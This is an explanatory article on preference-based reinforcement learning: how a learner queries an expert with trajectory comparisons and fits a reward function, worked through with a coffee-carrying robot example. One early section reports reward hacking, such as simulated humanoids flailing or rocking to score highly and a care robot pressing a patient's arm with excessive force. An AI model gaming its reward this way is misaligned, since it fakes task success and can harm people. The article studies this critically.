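# Learning a reward function from trajectory comparisons: how a policy-search learner queries an expert, and what the queries cost

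## What does the learner have to work with when there is no reward?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to behave well when nobody can supply a numerical score for its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program (the learner) tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. Somebody has to write the function that produces the reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the learner instead shows an expert two stretches of behaviour. The expert only has to say which is better, and the learner has to infer from the answers how it should behave. In many experiments, the expert is a program, called a simulated expert, that answers using a reward the learner cannot see.

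### One task, with a reward and without

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the arm's joint angles and the cup's position. An action is the arm's next small movement. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $\tau = \{s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_n\}$.

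To score a trajectory, a designer picks some measurable features of each state. For the coffee task these are the arm's distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its distance from the person, and how upright the cup is. The designer then gives each feature a weight and adds everything up:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_t w^\top \phi(s_t)=w^\top\psi(\tau)$$

Here $\phi(s_t)$ is the list of feature values at step $t$, $w$ is the list of weights, and $\psi(\tau)$ is the feature sum, a single vector that describes the whole trajectory. Many methods also multiply the features at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below one, so that later steps count for less. Once $w$ is fixed, the learner can begin policy search. It runs its policy several times, scores the trajectories, makes the actions in the high-scoring ones more probable, and repeats.

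Without $w$, the learner has nothing to score with. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) starts from this position. Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process, which has states $S$, actions $A$, a transition function $\delta(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a discount factor and a reward. The paper removes only the reward. The learner does not know $\delta$ either, so it can find out what a policy does only by running it.

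*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) replaces the reward function with the expert's preferences and calls the result a Markov decision process with preferences, $(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho)$. The new symbols are $\mu$, the distribution of starting states, and $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$, the probability that the expert prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. It is a probability because experts make mistakes. The learner never observes $\rho$. It has only a set $\zeta$ of answers, each of which records that one trajectory was preferred to another and took some of the expert's attention to produce.

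### Why not simply write the reward?

One reason is reward hacking, where the learner maximises the reward as written without doing the task. The 2017 survey describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera registers no dirt, so it might cover the dirt up. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), some simulated humanoids trained to walk or crawl score highly on the benchmark's own reward while flailing wildly. To check that the reward was at fault, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, and these earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching an itch while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

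A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else states the goal accurately, but a beginner almost never succeeds and so learns almost nothing. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called shaping, and the reward then has to both define the goal and lead the learner towards it. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward for a small grid world in which an agent must quench its thirst before it can eat, and should spend as much time as possible fed. In 53 per cent of cases, the best policy under the expert's own reward was not the intended one. The experts tended to judge how good each step was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards from all the steps. For example, if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for being fed, the optimal policy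 is to stand at the water and drink.

An infinitely negative reward would tell the learner never to cause a catastrophe, but standard algorithms break on it, so the designer has to choose a finite number. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier chemotherapy simulation in which the patient's death had a reward of −60. There is no medical reason to prefer −60 to −50 or −600. The simulation's designers also had to choose four thresholds and eight scores to balance tumour size against the drug's toxicity, and they noticed that these choices strongly affected the results. In the coffee task, the designer similarly has to decide how many centimetres of distance from the laptop are worth one degree of tilt.

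In practice, people choose reward weights by trial and error. All eight teams that described their reward design for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had adjusted a weighted sum by hand until the result looked satisfactory. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 11 practitioners do this for a simulated moon lander with eight weights. Five worked unaided and changed the weights 50 times on average, and landers trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad in 20 per cent of attempts. The other six saw a running score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's comparisons of landing clips. They averaged 44 changes and reached 63 per cent. The groups are tiny, but the result suggests that pairwise comparisons can help people tune rewards by hand.

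Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found that people without AI expertise could specify rewards about as accurately as goals, though they strongly preferred goals. This is some evidence against the idea that laypeople cannot think in rewards at all. The tasks were simple and deterministic, so the finding applies less to a robot arm with several competing features.

Language models now also do much of the work of writing reward functions. They propose reward code, train a policy on it, and revise the code based on the outcome. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the resulting rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. Somebody still has to judge the behaviour, though. In that study, 9 of 67 humanoid policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, but two of the paper's authors watched the trained humanoids and found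 all 9 unnatural.

### Writing, demonstrating, comparing

Whoever writes a reward has to assign numbers in advance to everything that matters and foresee what behaviour they will produce when optimised. With a demonstration, the person performs the task instead, and the learner infers a reward that would explain what it was shown, which is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, point out that arms with many joints are hard to steer by hand, and that people do not always demonstrate the behaviour they want. Earlier research on driving, for example, suggests that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Because attention is limited, a user in the coffee task may also guide the arm carefully around the laptop but forget about the person, a gap that Merker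 and colleagues try to close with comparisons afterwards. And if all the trajectories come from the expert, the learner cannot get feedback on new behaviour, so it cannot improve on the demonstrations.

The expert only has to watch two runs and pick one in a comparison, so she can judge behaviour she could neither perform nor describe. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note, whereas a demonstration carries information about every moment of the movement. Comparisons therefore take less work each, but the learner needs more of them, and the expert's total effort may rise or fall. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, participants who had to compare every pair of settings completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons in half an hour and were severely fatigued. A learner that chooses its queries may need far fewer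 comparisons.

The expert could also compare single actions or single states. Wirth and colleagues argue in their survey that whole trajectories are the least demanding to compare, because the expert can see the outcome, while judging a single action requires the expert to foresee where it leads. But comparing trajectories makes the learner's task harder, because it has to work out which of the many steps in a trajectory led the expert to prefer it.

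### What counts as better, and what counts as undominated

Fürnkranz and colleagues define three cases using one relation, $\tau \succeq \tau'$, which means that trajectory $\tau$ is at least as good as trajectory $\tau'$.

- Strict preference, $\tau \succ \tau'$: $\tau$ is at least as good as $\tau'$, and the reverse does not hold.
- Indifference, $\tau \sim \tau'$: each is at least as good as the other.
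- Incomparability, $\tau \perp \tau'$: neither is at least as good as the other.

The expert is indifferent between two coffee runs that differ only in their path through empty air. Two runs are incomparable if she cannot rank them, which may happen when one spills a little and the other passes close to the person's face.

A trajectory is undominated if it has not lost a comparison to any other trajectory judged so far, though the next one may beat it. This status depends entirely on the expert's answers, whereas anyone can compute Pareto dominance from the features. In the chemotherapy example, one course of treatment Pareto-dominates another if it is no worse on either peak toxicity or final tumour size and better on at least one of them. Suppose treatment A leaves a smaller tumour and treatment B is less toxic. Neither Pareto-dominates the other, but a doctor may well prefer A, and B is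 then dominated for the preference learner's purposes. A trajectory that is worse on every feature stays undominated until the expert compares it with a better one. The two ideas are easy to confuse because Fürnkranz and colleagues used Pareto dominance in place of the doctor's judgement whenever the patient survived both treatments.

### The objective, and what it leaves out

The probability that policy $\pi$ produces a particular trajectory is the probability of its start multiplied by the probability of every action and every transition along the way:

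$$P_\pi(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\delta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Ideally the learner would find the policy most likely to produce trajectories that nothing can beat. Identifying these would take the expert's verdict on every possible pair, so Wirth and colleagues settle in 2016 for the trajectories that she has already judged. If $\tau_{\succ k}$ is the winner of the $k$-th comparison and $\tau_{\prec k}$ the loser, they look for

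$$\arg\max_\pi \sum_k \big(P_\pi(\tau_{\succ k}) - P_\pi(\tau_{\prec k})\big)$$

The objective is to make the winners probable and the losers improbable. The sum multiplies each judged trajectory's probability by its wins minus its losses, and a trajectory that the expert has never seen has a coefficient of zero. A flawless delivery of the coffee and a run that spills it over the laptop therefore count the same if she has seen neither. Taken literally, the objective favors repeating old successes and gives no guidance on what to try next.

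The sum can even favour a policy that reproduces a run the expert has since ranked below another. Suppose run A beats B, C and D, then loses to a new run E. A has three wins and one loss, a balance of two, while E has a balance of one, so the sum is larger for a policy that reproduces A than for one that reproduces E. The 2017 survey suggests giving the most weight to comparisons about the least dominated trajectories. According to the survey, existing methods all used equal weights but got a similar effect by asking mainly about trajectories near the top of the ranking.

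The sum is therefore better read as the aim than as a procedure. Wirth and colleagues say that the policy must also generate new and significantly different trajectories, some of which may beat the current best. For that, the learner needs a way to extend the expert's judgments to trajectories nobody has judged.

### What the methods usually assume

Most methods assume that both trajectories in a query begin in the same state. Otherwise the expert's choice might reflect an easier start instead of better behaviour, and in 2017 Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could separate the two. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two clips in a pair still share their start, goal and obstacles. When a task has several starting states, a common approach is to add an artificial state before them, from which the true start is drawn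 at random. Both trajectories then formally begin in the same state, but the expert may still have to compare an easy start with a hard one.

Methods also tend to assume that the expert can rank every pair. The preferences then form a total order, and some numerical score reproduces the ranking. Wirth and Fürnkranz explain in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that when the expert can't compare some pairs, there may be no single best trajectory, only a set of trajectories that no other trajectory beats.

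The most doubtful assumption is that the expert's standard, the true reward, is a sum over time steps. This held by construction in most of the 2016 experiments, because a simulated expert preferred whichever run had the larger undiscounted sum of hidden rewards. Even this expert did not match the learner's assumptions exactly, because the learner discounted its own sums with $\gamma = 0.98$ and so gave a feature 50 steps into a run about 36 per cent of the weight the expert gave it. With human experts, the assumption can fail. In the user study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short clips with the total reward displayed above each one, and in some comparisons most of them chose the clip with the lower total, since a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect.

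### What the learner can build from the answers

The learner can search directly for a policy that fits the expert's preferences. It can learn a preference model, which predicts which of two actions the expert would favour in a given state. Or it can fit a learned reward, a function that assigns a number to any trajectory, including those the expert has never seen. Many such functions fit the same answers, because comparisons determine only the order of the trajectories, not the reward at each step. Wirth and colleagues (2016) use a learned reward, which they call a utility function because it changes as new answers arrive. They refit it in every round of a four-step cycle, before updating the policy and sending the expert the next trajectories.

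## How does one round of the loop run, and why keep only undominated trajectories?

Each round of the four-step cycle that Wirth and colleagues published in 2016 starts by fitting a reward to the expert's answers. At the very beginning there are no answers to fit, so the learner also needs an opening step. With $\tau^*$ for the best-so-far trajectory and $\zeta$ for the set of answers, the whole procedure is:

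0. Once only: run the starting policy $N$ times. Ask the expert to compare two randomly chosen pairs, store the answers in $\zeta$, and let $\tau^*$ be a trajectory that has not lost.
1. Fit the learned reward to all the answers in $\zeta$.
2. Improve the policy, so that it tends to earn more of the learned reward.
3. Run the new policy $N$ times.
4. Take the $M$ new trajectories with the highest expected learned reward. Ask the expert to compare each of them with $\tau^*$, and add each answer to $\zeta$. Whenever the new trajectory wins, make it the new $\tau^*$. Go back to step 1.

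The learned reward in step 4 is an expected value because one version of the method averages over the weights that plausibly fit the expert's answers.

In the experiments, $N$ was 10. After the two opening queries, the learner made one query per round, so $M$ was in effect 1. Wirth and colleagues kept these numbers the same for every task, reasoning that tuning them would add a lot to a real expert's workload. They tuned some other settings by hand on the same tasks, including how far the policy may move in one update. With a human expert, each trial setting would have needed its own set of comparisons, which the paper's query counts don't include.

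On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, the learner went through 40 rounds, with about 400 runs and 41 comparisons, so the expert never saw roughly nine runs in ten. The learner still uses those runs, because each step records where an action led from a given state, and the policy update uses the steps from all runs, old and new. The learned reward changes whenever the expert answers a query, so the learner then recomputes the rewards of the old steps.

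The learner therefore uses the learned reward in step 2 to decide which behaviour to aim for, and in step 4 to pick the run that the expert is most likely to favour. The expert's answer then tests that pick.

The random opening queries can fail to produce a preference. In the acrobot task, a two-link arm has to swing itself up, and the simulated expert preferred whichever run reached the goal in fewer steps. Under a random policy, few runs reach the goal within the 500-step limit, and two runs that both fail are tied. Wirth and colleagues made sure that every acrobot experiment produced a preference within its first three rounds. A learner with a human expert has no such guarantee and might use several queries on pairs of failed runs before getting an informative answer.

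### Three queries, worked through

Suppose the designer of the coffee-carrying arm uses only two features, progress towards the goal and smoothness of movement. Their weights in the expert's true reward are 1 and 0.5, which the learner never sees. The table lists five trajectories with their feature sums, their true reward, and the reward the learner would assign them under two successive estimates of the weights.

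| Trajectory | Progress, smoothness | True reward | Learned reward with (1, −1) | Learned reward with (1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.3 |
| B | 2, 4 | 4 | −2 | 3.2 |
| C | 5, 2 | 6 | 3 | 5.6 |
| D | 3, 5 | 5.5 | −2 | 4.5 |
| E | 4, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The learner first asks the expert to compare A and B. The expert slightly prefers A, but the learner receives only the choice, not the strength of the preference. A made more progress than B but moved much less smoothly, so one explanation is that the expert likes progress and dislikes smoothness. The learner chooses the weights (1, −1), which fit the answer but have the wrong sign for smoothness.

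The learner updates its policy and produces three new runs, C, D and E. Under the current estimate, E scores 4, C scores 3 and D scores −2, so E looks best, although it is actually the worst of the three. The learner then compares E with A. A scores 4.5 to E's 4, so it remains the best so far.

The lost query was informative because E made exactly as much progress as A and differed only in being jerkier, so A's win over E means that the expert gives smoothness a positive weight. If the weight of progress is 1, A's win over B means that the weight of smoothness is below two thirds. The true weight, 0.5, lies between these bounds, but the two comparisons don't narrow it further, and the learner picks 0.3.

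C and D are the candidates again. The learner now scores C at 5.6 and D at 4.5, and queries the expert about C. The expert prefers C to A, so C becomes the new $\tau^*$. C is better than A on both features, so any positive weights would have predicted this answer. The query therefore gave the learner a better trajectory but no new information about the weights, whereas the query about E had improved its reward estimate without changing the best trajectory.

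However, C and D might not be available again. In the 2016 version, each round's candidates come only from the current policy, as Wirth and colleagues point out in their survey, so the arm would have to produce C and D a second time by chance. Wirth's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, develops the same cycle further and lets the learner choose from every trajectory it has observed. That version could return to C as soon as the estimate changed, without moving the arm.

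Five trajectories make ten pairs, and the learner queried the expert about three. It did not learn that B and E are equally good, or whether D is better than A, but neither fact would have helped it find C.

### Where the comparison with the best so far came from

The cycle goes back to work on robot swarms. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes four steps much like those above. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against others, the learner estimates from the rankings how good a policy is, and the robot uses the estimate to build its next candidate. In a swarm, the goal is set for the whole group, so a designer can hardly specify a reward for each robot, but an expert can still tell whether the swarm did better than last time.

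Between demonstrations, the robot searches on its own. In a maze task, Akrour and colleagues had it make seven random variations of its controller, run each one, and keep the one that scored best on the learned estimate plus a bonus for novelty. The robot repeated this ten times, making 70 runs before the expert saw the next demonstration.

The opening comparison was also a concern, because random controllers tend to behave in dull ways that are hard to rank. So the robot chose its first two demonstrations from a batch of random policies. The first was the policy whose run was spread most evenly over many different combinations of sensor readings and motor commands, and the second was the policy that differed most from the first. In the experiments, choosing them this way made little difference after the first few demonstrations, and in a task with two robots it may have done harm by the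 end.

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) kept this structure and changed only how the robot picks its next candidate. The expert compares each new demonstration with the previous best one and supplies a single bit, which records whether the new one is an improvement. A program stood in for the expert in all the experiments in both papers.

*APRIL* describes the 2011 method as working in the same way, with each demonstration ranked against the previous best. But the 2011 paper has the expert place each new policy among all the earlier ones, which gives the learner $t(t-1)/2$ ordered pairs after $t$ demonstrations. After 16 demonstrations, that is 120 ordered pairs, compared with 15 answers if the expert compares each new policy only with the best so far. The full ranking also takes more work, since placing a 16th policy among 15 ranked ones takes four comparisons instead of one,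 even if the expert always compares it with the middle of the remaining range. The 2011 paper plots its results against calls to the expert and treats each demonstration as one call, so its figures probably understate the number of pairwise judgements, and they are not directly comparable with those in *APRIL*.

In 2016, Wirth and colleagues adopted the comparison with the best run so far, but replaced the trial-and-error search over controllers with a policy update that learns from the individual steps of each run. Ten runs per query were then enough. According to the survey, most other methods that worked without an environment model could not reuse old runs.

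### Why the current winners have to stand in for the best

A trajectory is dominated in the full sense if some possible trajectory would beat it. If the expert answers correctly, one loss proves that a trajectory is dominated. But however many comparisons it wins, it may still be dominated by a trajectory that the learner has never produced.

Even tiny problems have too many policies to check. In one of the 2011 experiments, a robot on a four-by-four grid has to get from one corner to the opposite one and stay there. With four possible moves in each of 16 squares, there are $4^{16}$ policies, or about 4.3 billion. Akrour and colleagues describe each policy by the share of time the robot spends in each state, which leaves 6,334 policies that the learner can tell apart. Proving by comparisons alone that one of them is the best would take 6,333 queries, because each of the others has to lose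 at least once. The learner found an optimal policy at around the 30th query, but the expert's answers up to then could not have shown that it was optimal. Such a proof is impossible for a robot arm that can move continuously, because it has infinitely many trajectories.

This is why Wirth and colleagues keep only the current winners. If the expert's preferences are consistent, this loses little, because a trajectory that beats $\tau^*$ must also be better than everything $\tau^*$ has beaten, and everything those trajectories have beaten in turn. A single query comparing a new trajectory with $\tau^*$ therefore settles whether it is the best so far. Comparing it with any other trajectory would not be enough. If it beats the second-best, for instance, the learner still doesn't know whether it is the best.

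A new trajectory that loses to $\tau^*$ could rank anywhere below it, so this comparison provides less information than a full ranking and puts fewer constraints on the learned reward. But finding a policy that produces very good trajectories doesn't require knowing the exact order of the mediocre ones.

If the expert can rank every pair and never declares a tie, the set of undominated trajectories shrinks to one, because each comparison between two of its members removes exactly one. Once only $\tau^*$ is left, each new trajectory is compared with it and the loser is removed, so the set returns to one. Before that, the set may be larger. For example, if the first two queries involve four different trajectories, they leave two winners that have not been compared with each other. The 2016 paper accordingly describes comparing new trajectories with the "current best ones", in the plural.

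The expert may also be allowed to answer that two trajectories are incomparable. Both then stay in the set, and the learner may have to compare the next candidate with each of them. If the set holds both the coffee run that spills a little and the one that passes close to the person's face, a new run that beats the first must still be compared with the second, so the learner needs two queries instead of one. With five incomparable trajectories, it may need five.

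Keeping a single $\tau^*$ also saves computation, which Wirth gives as a reason for the design in the thesis. The learner there scores possible queries before choosing one. After 40 rounds it has about 400 trajectories, which make nearly 80,000 pairs. If every query includes $\tau^*$, the learner only has to score about 400 of them.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it relies so much on one trajectory. If the expert mistakenly prefers a worse new trajectory, the learner drops its best one. In the 2016 version, the learner compares only new trajectories with the current best, so the dropped one can't return unless the policy happens to produce it again. In the thesis version, it remains a candidate, so the learner could pick it for a later query and undo the mistake.

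### Forty-five queries, nine or one

Comparing every pair of ten new trajectories takes $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ queries. Finding only the best of $M$ trajectories takes $M-1$ queries, or nine here, because each query eliminates one trajectory. Wirth and colleagues use the learned reward to eliminate most of the trajectories and ask the expert only one query per round. Over 25 rounds, the three approaches take 1,125, 225 and 26 queries, including one extra query at the start of the third.

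The single query relies on a learned reward that may be badly wrong. In the example, it led the learner to pick the worst of its three candidates. If the learner had asked the expert to find the best of C, D and E, it would have needed two queries to identify C and a third to compare C with A. With one query per round, it needed two in total, but it also needed another round of policy update and new runs, and it was lucky that C turned up again.

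In their survey, Wirth and colleagues sort existing methods by how they trade off runs against queries. Exhaustive methods have the expert compare every pair in a batch. Greedy methods optimise the policy fully against the current objective, then show the expert a trajectory from the result. Interleaved methods stop the optimisation early, query the expert, and continue with the corrected objective. Akrour and colleagues' 2011 and 2012 methods are interleaved because they stop the search after a fixed number of iterations, and the four-step cycle is interleaved because it queries the expert after every policy update.

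| Querying | Example | Runs before the next update of the learned preferences | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | every-visit preference Monte Carlo, largest setting (Wirth) | 10 | 45 |
| Interleaved | the four-step cycle (Wirth and colleagues) | 10 | 1 |
| Interleaved | the maze task of 2011 (Akrour and colleagues) | 70 | 1 ranking |
| Greedy | programming by feedback, a 2014 method | as many as full optimisation takes | 1 |

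Exhaustive querying gets the most information from each run, which makes sense only if runs are scarce and the expert has time to spare. Usually the expert's time is scarcer, because a robot or a simulator can work unattended. The number of queries also grows quickly. An earlier method by Fürnkranz and colleagues compares every pair of actions in a sample of states, and Wirth calculates that with 10 states, 3 actions and 10 runs for each, it needs at least 300 preferences before it can update the policy once.

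Greedy querying requires far less input from the expert, but it can waste many runs. Early on, the objective is based on only a few answers and is likely to be wrong. In the example, the objective penalised smoothness after the first answer. A greedy learner would have optimised that objective fully, practising the fastest and jerkiest movement it could find, before querying the expert again. The interleaved learner detected the error after one batch of runs.

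The survey argues for interleaving on these grounds, and an experiment in the thesis is relevant to that argument. Wirth tested an earlier algorithm, every-visit preference Monte Carlo, which uses trajectory comparisons to learn which action the expert would prefer in a given state. The algorithm collected 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 trajectories per round and got a preference for every pair, so it received 1 to 45 preferences per round. The total number of preferences was the same in every condition. The three tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and the acrobot, each with a simulated expert and 100 repetitions.

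The number of comparisons needed per round depended on how the algorithm divided credit for a win among the actions in the trajectory. One variant assumed that every step contributed equally. It needed only one comparison per round on all three tasks, and asking for more before the next policy update brought no benefit. The other variant only estimated the probability that a given action had been responsible. It also needed one comparison per round on the car task, but 15 for the pole and 45 for the acrobot to learn reliably. The learner needs some minimum number of answers per round, which is hard to know in advance, but Wirth concludes that beyond this minimum it is usually better to update the policy and ask again than to ask more about the old policy.

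The experiment favours frequent updates partly because it counts only preferences, not runs. To collect 900 preferences, the learner needs 900 rounds and 1,800 runs at one preference per round, but only 20 rounds and 200 runs at 45 per round. The learner that updated more often had therefore seen nine times as many trajectories, which may explain some of its advantage. The difference doesn't matter if runs take almost no time or effort, but on a physical robot that wears out or needs someone to reset it, the extra runs could reverse the conclusion.

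There is less evidence comparing interleaved with greedy querying. The thesis compares a later version of the four-step cycle with programming by feedback, and the cycle does better in a small grid world. On a bicycle-balancing task where the simulated expert makes mistakes, the cycle has the better median, but its weakest quarter of runs does worse. Wirth suggests that full optimisation produces trajectories that differ more from one another, which the expert is less likely to confuse. The two methods also represent the policy differently, and the published results for programming by feedback rest on only 10 runs, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the timing of the queries.

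Query counts also leave out the time the expert spends waiting. In the thesis, a single round took between 1 and 30 minutes of computing, mostly to fit the policy. At one query per round, a person answering 25 queries would have to be available for roughly 25 minutes to 12 hours to do a few minutes of judging. The wait doesn't matter with a simulated expert, and faster computers or a simpler policy would shorten it. Otherwise, the learner can ask several questions at a time, though some of them will be about a policy it is about to replace.

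## How do comparisons become a reward function?

Step 1 of the cycle turns the stored answers into weights. The reward is linear in the features, so a trajectory with feature sum $\psi(\tau)$ scores $w^\top\psi(\tau)$. The $k$-th answer means that the winner should score more than the loser:

$$d_k(w)=w^\top\big(\psi(\tau_{\succ k})-\psi(\tau_{\prec k})\big)>0$$

In the coffee example, A has the feature sum (4, 1) and B has (2, 4), so the answer "A beats B" gives the difference (2, −3) and the condition $2w_1-3w_2>0$, where $w_1$ is the weight of progress and $w_2$ the weight of smoothness. The answer "A beats E" gives the difference (0, 1) and the condition $w_2>0$.

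Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so only their direction matters. With two features, the possible directions form a circle, and each answer rules out half of it. The first answer leaves 180 degrees, and the second leaves about 34, where the smoothness weight ranges from zero to two thirds of the progress weight. *APRIL* calls the remaining weights the version space.

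The learner still has to choose among them. The simplest rule is to minimise the number of violated answers, which is called the 0–1 loss:

$$\min_w \sum_k \mathbb{I}\big(d_k(w)\le 0\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Wirth and colleagues (2016) start from this rule but point out that it doesn't determine a single solution. All the weights within the 34 degrees have a loss of zero, and dividing them by a thousand keeps the loss at zero while making the difference between winner and loser negligible. The loss is also hard to minimise, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same and so doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Practical methods therefore also favour weights under which winners beat losers by a clear margin. They differ in how many of the expert's answers they allow the weights to violate in exchange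 for that margin.

### The ranking support vector machine

Akrour and colleagues fitted their rewards with a ranking support vector machine in both 2011 and 2012. It solves

$$\min_{w,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_k \xi_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_k(w)\ge 1-\xi_k,\quad \xi_k\ge 0$$

Each winner should score at least 1 more than its loser. The slack $\xi_k$ is how far answer $k$ falls short of that margin, and $C$ sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. The first term keeps the weights small, since otherwise the learner could reach any margin by scaling them up. Joachims addressed a similar ranking problem for search results in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, using records of clicks because relevance judgments from experts were expensive.

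After "A beats B" alone, the solution is about (0.15, −0.23), which has the wrong sign for smoothness and would lead the learner to pick E. After "A beats E" is added, the solution is (2, 1) if $C$ is at least 4; *APRIL* used 100. The weights (2, 1) are proportional to the true ones, (1, 0.5), but only by coincidence, because the two margin conditions happen to meet at that point. With $C=1$, the solution is about (0.62, 0.08), which fits both answers but makes smoothness only an eighth as important as progress.

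### The linear programme

Wirth and colleagues adapted a faster method from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The original looks for a reward under which a demonstrated policy scores higher than other policies. The adaptation puts the winner of each comparison in place of the demonstrated policy, and the loser in place of the others:

$$\max_w \sum_k c\big(d_k(w)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |w_j|\le 1,\qquad c(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x>0\\ 2x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

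The bounds on the weights stop them from growing without limit, and a violated answer counts double. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves very quickly.

It can also give the wrong result on the two answers above. With weights (1, −1), the first difference is $2+3=5$ and the second is −1, which the penalty doubles to −2, for a total of 3. With (1, 0), the total is $2+0=2$. The programme's solution is therefore (1, −1), which violates the second answer. Lowering the smoothness weight by 0.1 gains 0.3 on the first answer and loses 0.2 on the second, after doubling. The learner in the worked example moved to (1, 0.3) after the second query, but a learner using this method would not have.

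A penalty of more than three times would have moved the solution to (1, 0), where A and E tie. Adding the third answer, "C beats A", does not fix the problem either, because every smoothness weight from −1 to 0 then gives the same total of 3 and the software could return any of them.

### Two likelihoods

The third method treats the weights as uncertain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given the answers is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the answers:

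$$\Pr(w\mid\zeta)\propto \Pr(w)\,\Pr(\zeta\mid w)$$

The prior in the 2016 paper is a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight. With $n$ answers, the likelihood is

$$\Pr(\zeta\mid w)=\prod_{k}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{I}\big(d_k(w)>0\big)+\frac1n\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-m\,d_k(w)}}\right)$$

The first part depends only on whether the weights fit the answer. The second is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the winner's lead grows, and $m$ sets its steepness. The survey by Wirth and colleagues lists this likelihood beside the other methods' losses, but its table prints the inequality in the 0–1 term backwards.

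For the two answers and $m=1$, the weights (1, −1) give factors of 0.997 and 0.134, so their likelihood is about 0.13. The weights (1, 0.3) give 0.875 and 0.787, for a likelihood of about 0.69. Weights that fit both answers therefore get a much higher likelihood than weights that don't, but they differ little from one another. With the progress weight fixed at 1, the likelihood only falls from 0.71 to 0.62 as the smoothness weight rises from just above zero to just below two thirds. Averaging the smoothness weight over that range gives about a third, close to the 0.3 in the worked example.

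Wirth and colleagues chose the fractions $(n-1)/n$ and $1/n$ so that fitting another answer would always matter more than widening a margin. This holds if some weights fit every answer, but it can fail when the answers conflict, because the factor for a violated answer can be arbitrarily close to zero. Weights that violate one answer by a large amount may then have a lower likelihood than weights that violate two by a little.

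In his thesis, Wirth dropped the 0–1 part and kept only the sigmoid. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is now the usual choice. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, write it with a temperature $\beta$ in place of the steepness, where $\beta=1/m$:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))/\beta}}$$

In the model, the expert usually picks the better trajectory but errs more often when the two are similarly good. With $\beta=1$ and the true weights, she prefers A to B about 62 per cent of the time, and C to E about 88 per cent.

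For the same two answers, the plain sigmoid gives the weights (1, −1) a likelihood of 0.27 and the weights (1, 0.3) a likelihood of 0.43. It gives a higher likelihood to the weights that fit both answers, but the difference is smaller than in the mixed version. Steepness has a large effect, since with $m=5$ the two likelihoods are below 0.01 and about 0.81.

### What happens when answers contradict each other

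Suppose the expert compares A and B four times and prefers A three times, so no weights fit all four answers. The last column of the table shows the lead each method gives A over B, with the prior left out, $C=100$ and $m=1$.

| Method | After "A beats B" and "A beats E" | A's lead over B after three answers for A and one for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking support vector machine | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Linear programme | (1, −1) | 5, the most the bounds allow |
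| Mixed likelihood | (1, 0.3) is 5 times as likely as (1, −1) | just above 0 |
| Plain sigmoid | (1, 0.3) is 1.6 times as likely as (1, −1) | 1.1 |

The support vector machine sets the same lead of 1 for any clear majority, whether it is 60 per cent or 99. In the linear programme, one dissenting answer cancels two others, so a vote of two to one favours no particular lead and a vote of three to one favours the largest possible lead. The mixed likelihood follows the majority but keeps the lead tiny to limit the penalty for the answer it violates. Only the plain sigmoid learns from the proportions, so the learner can infer from the expert's inconsistency how strong her preference is. At a lead of 1.1, for example, the model gives her a three in four chance of choosing A.

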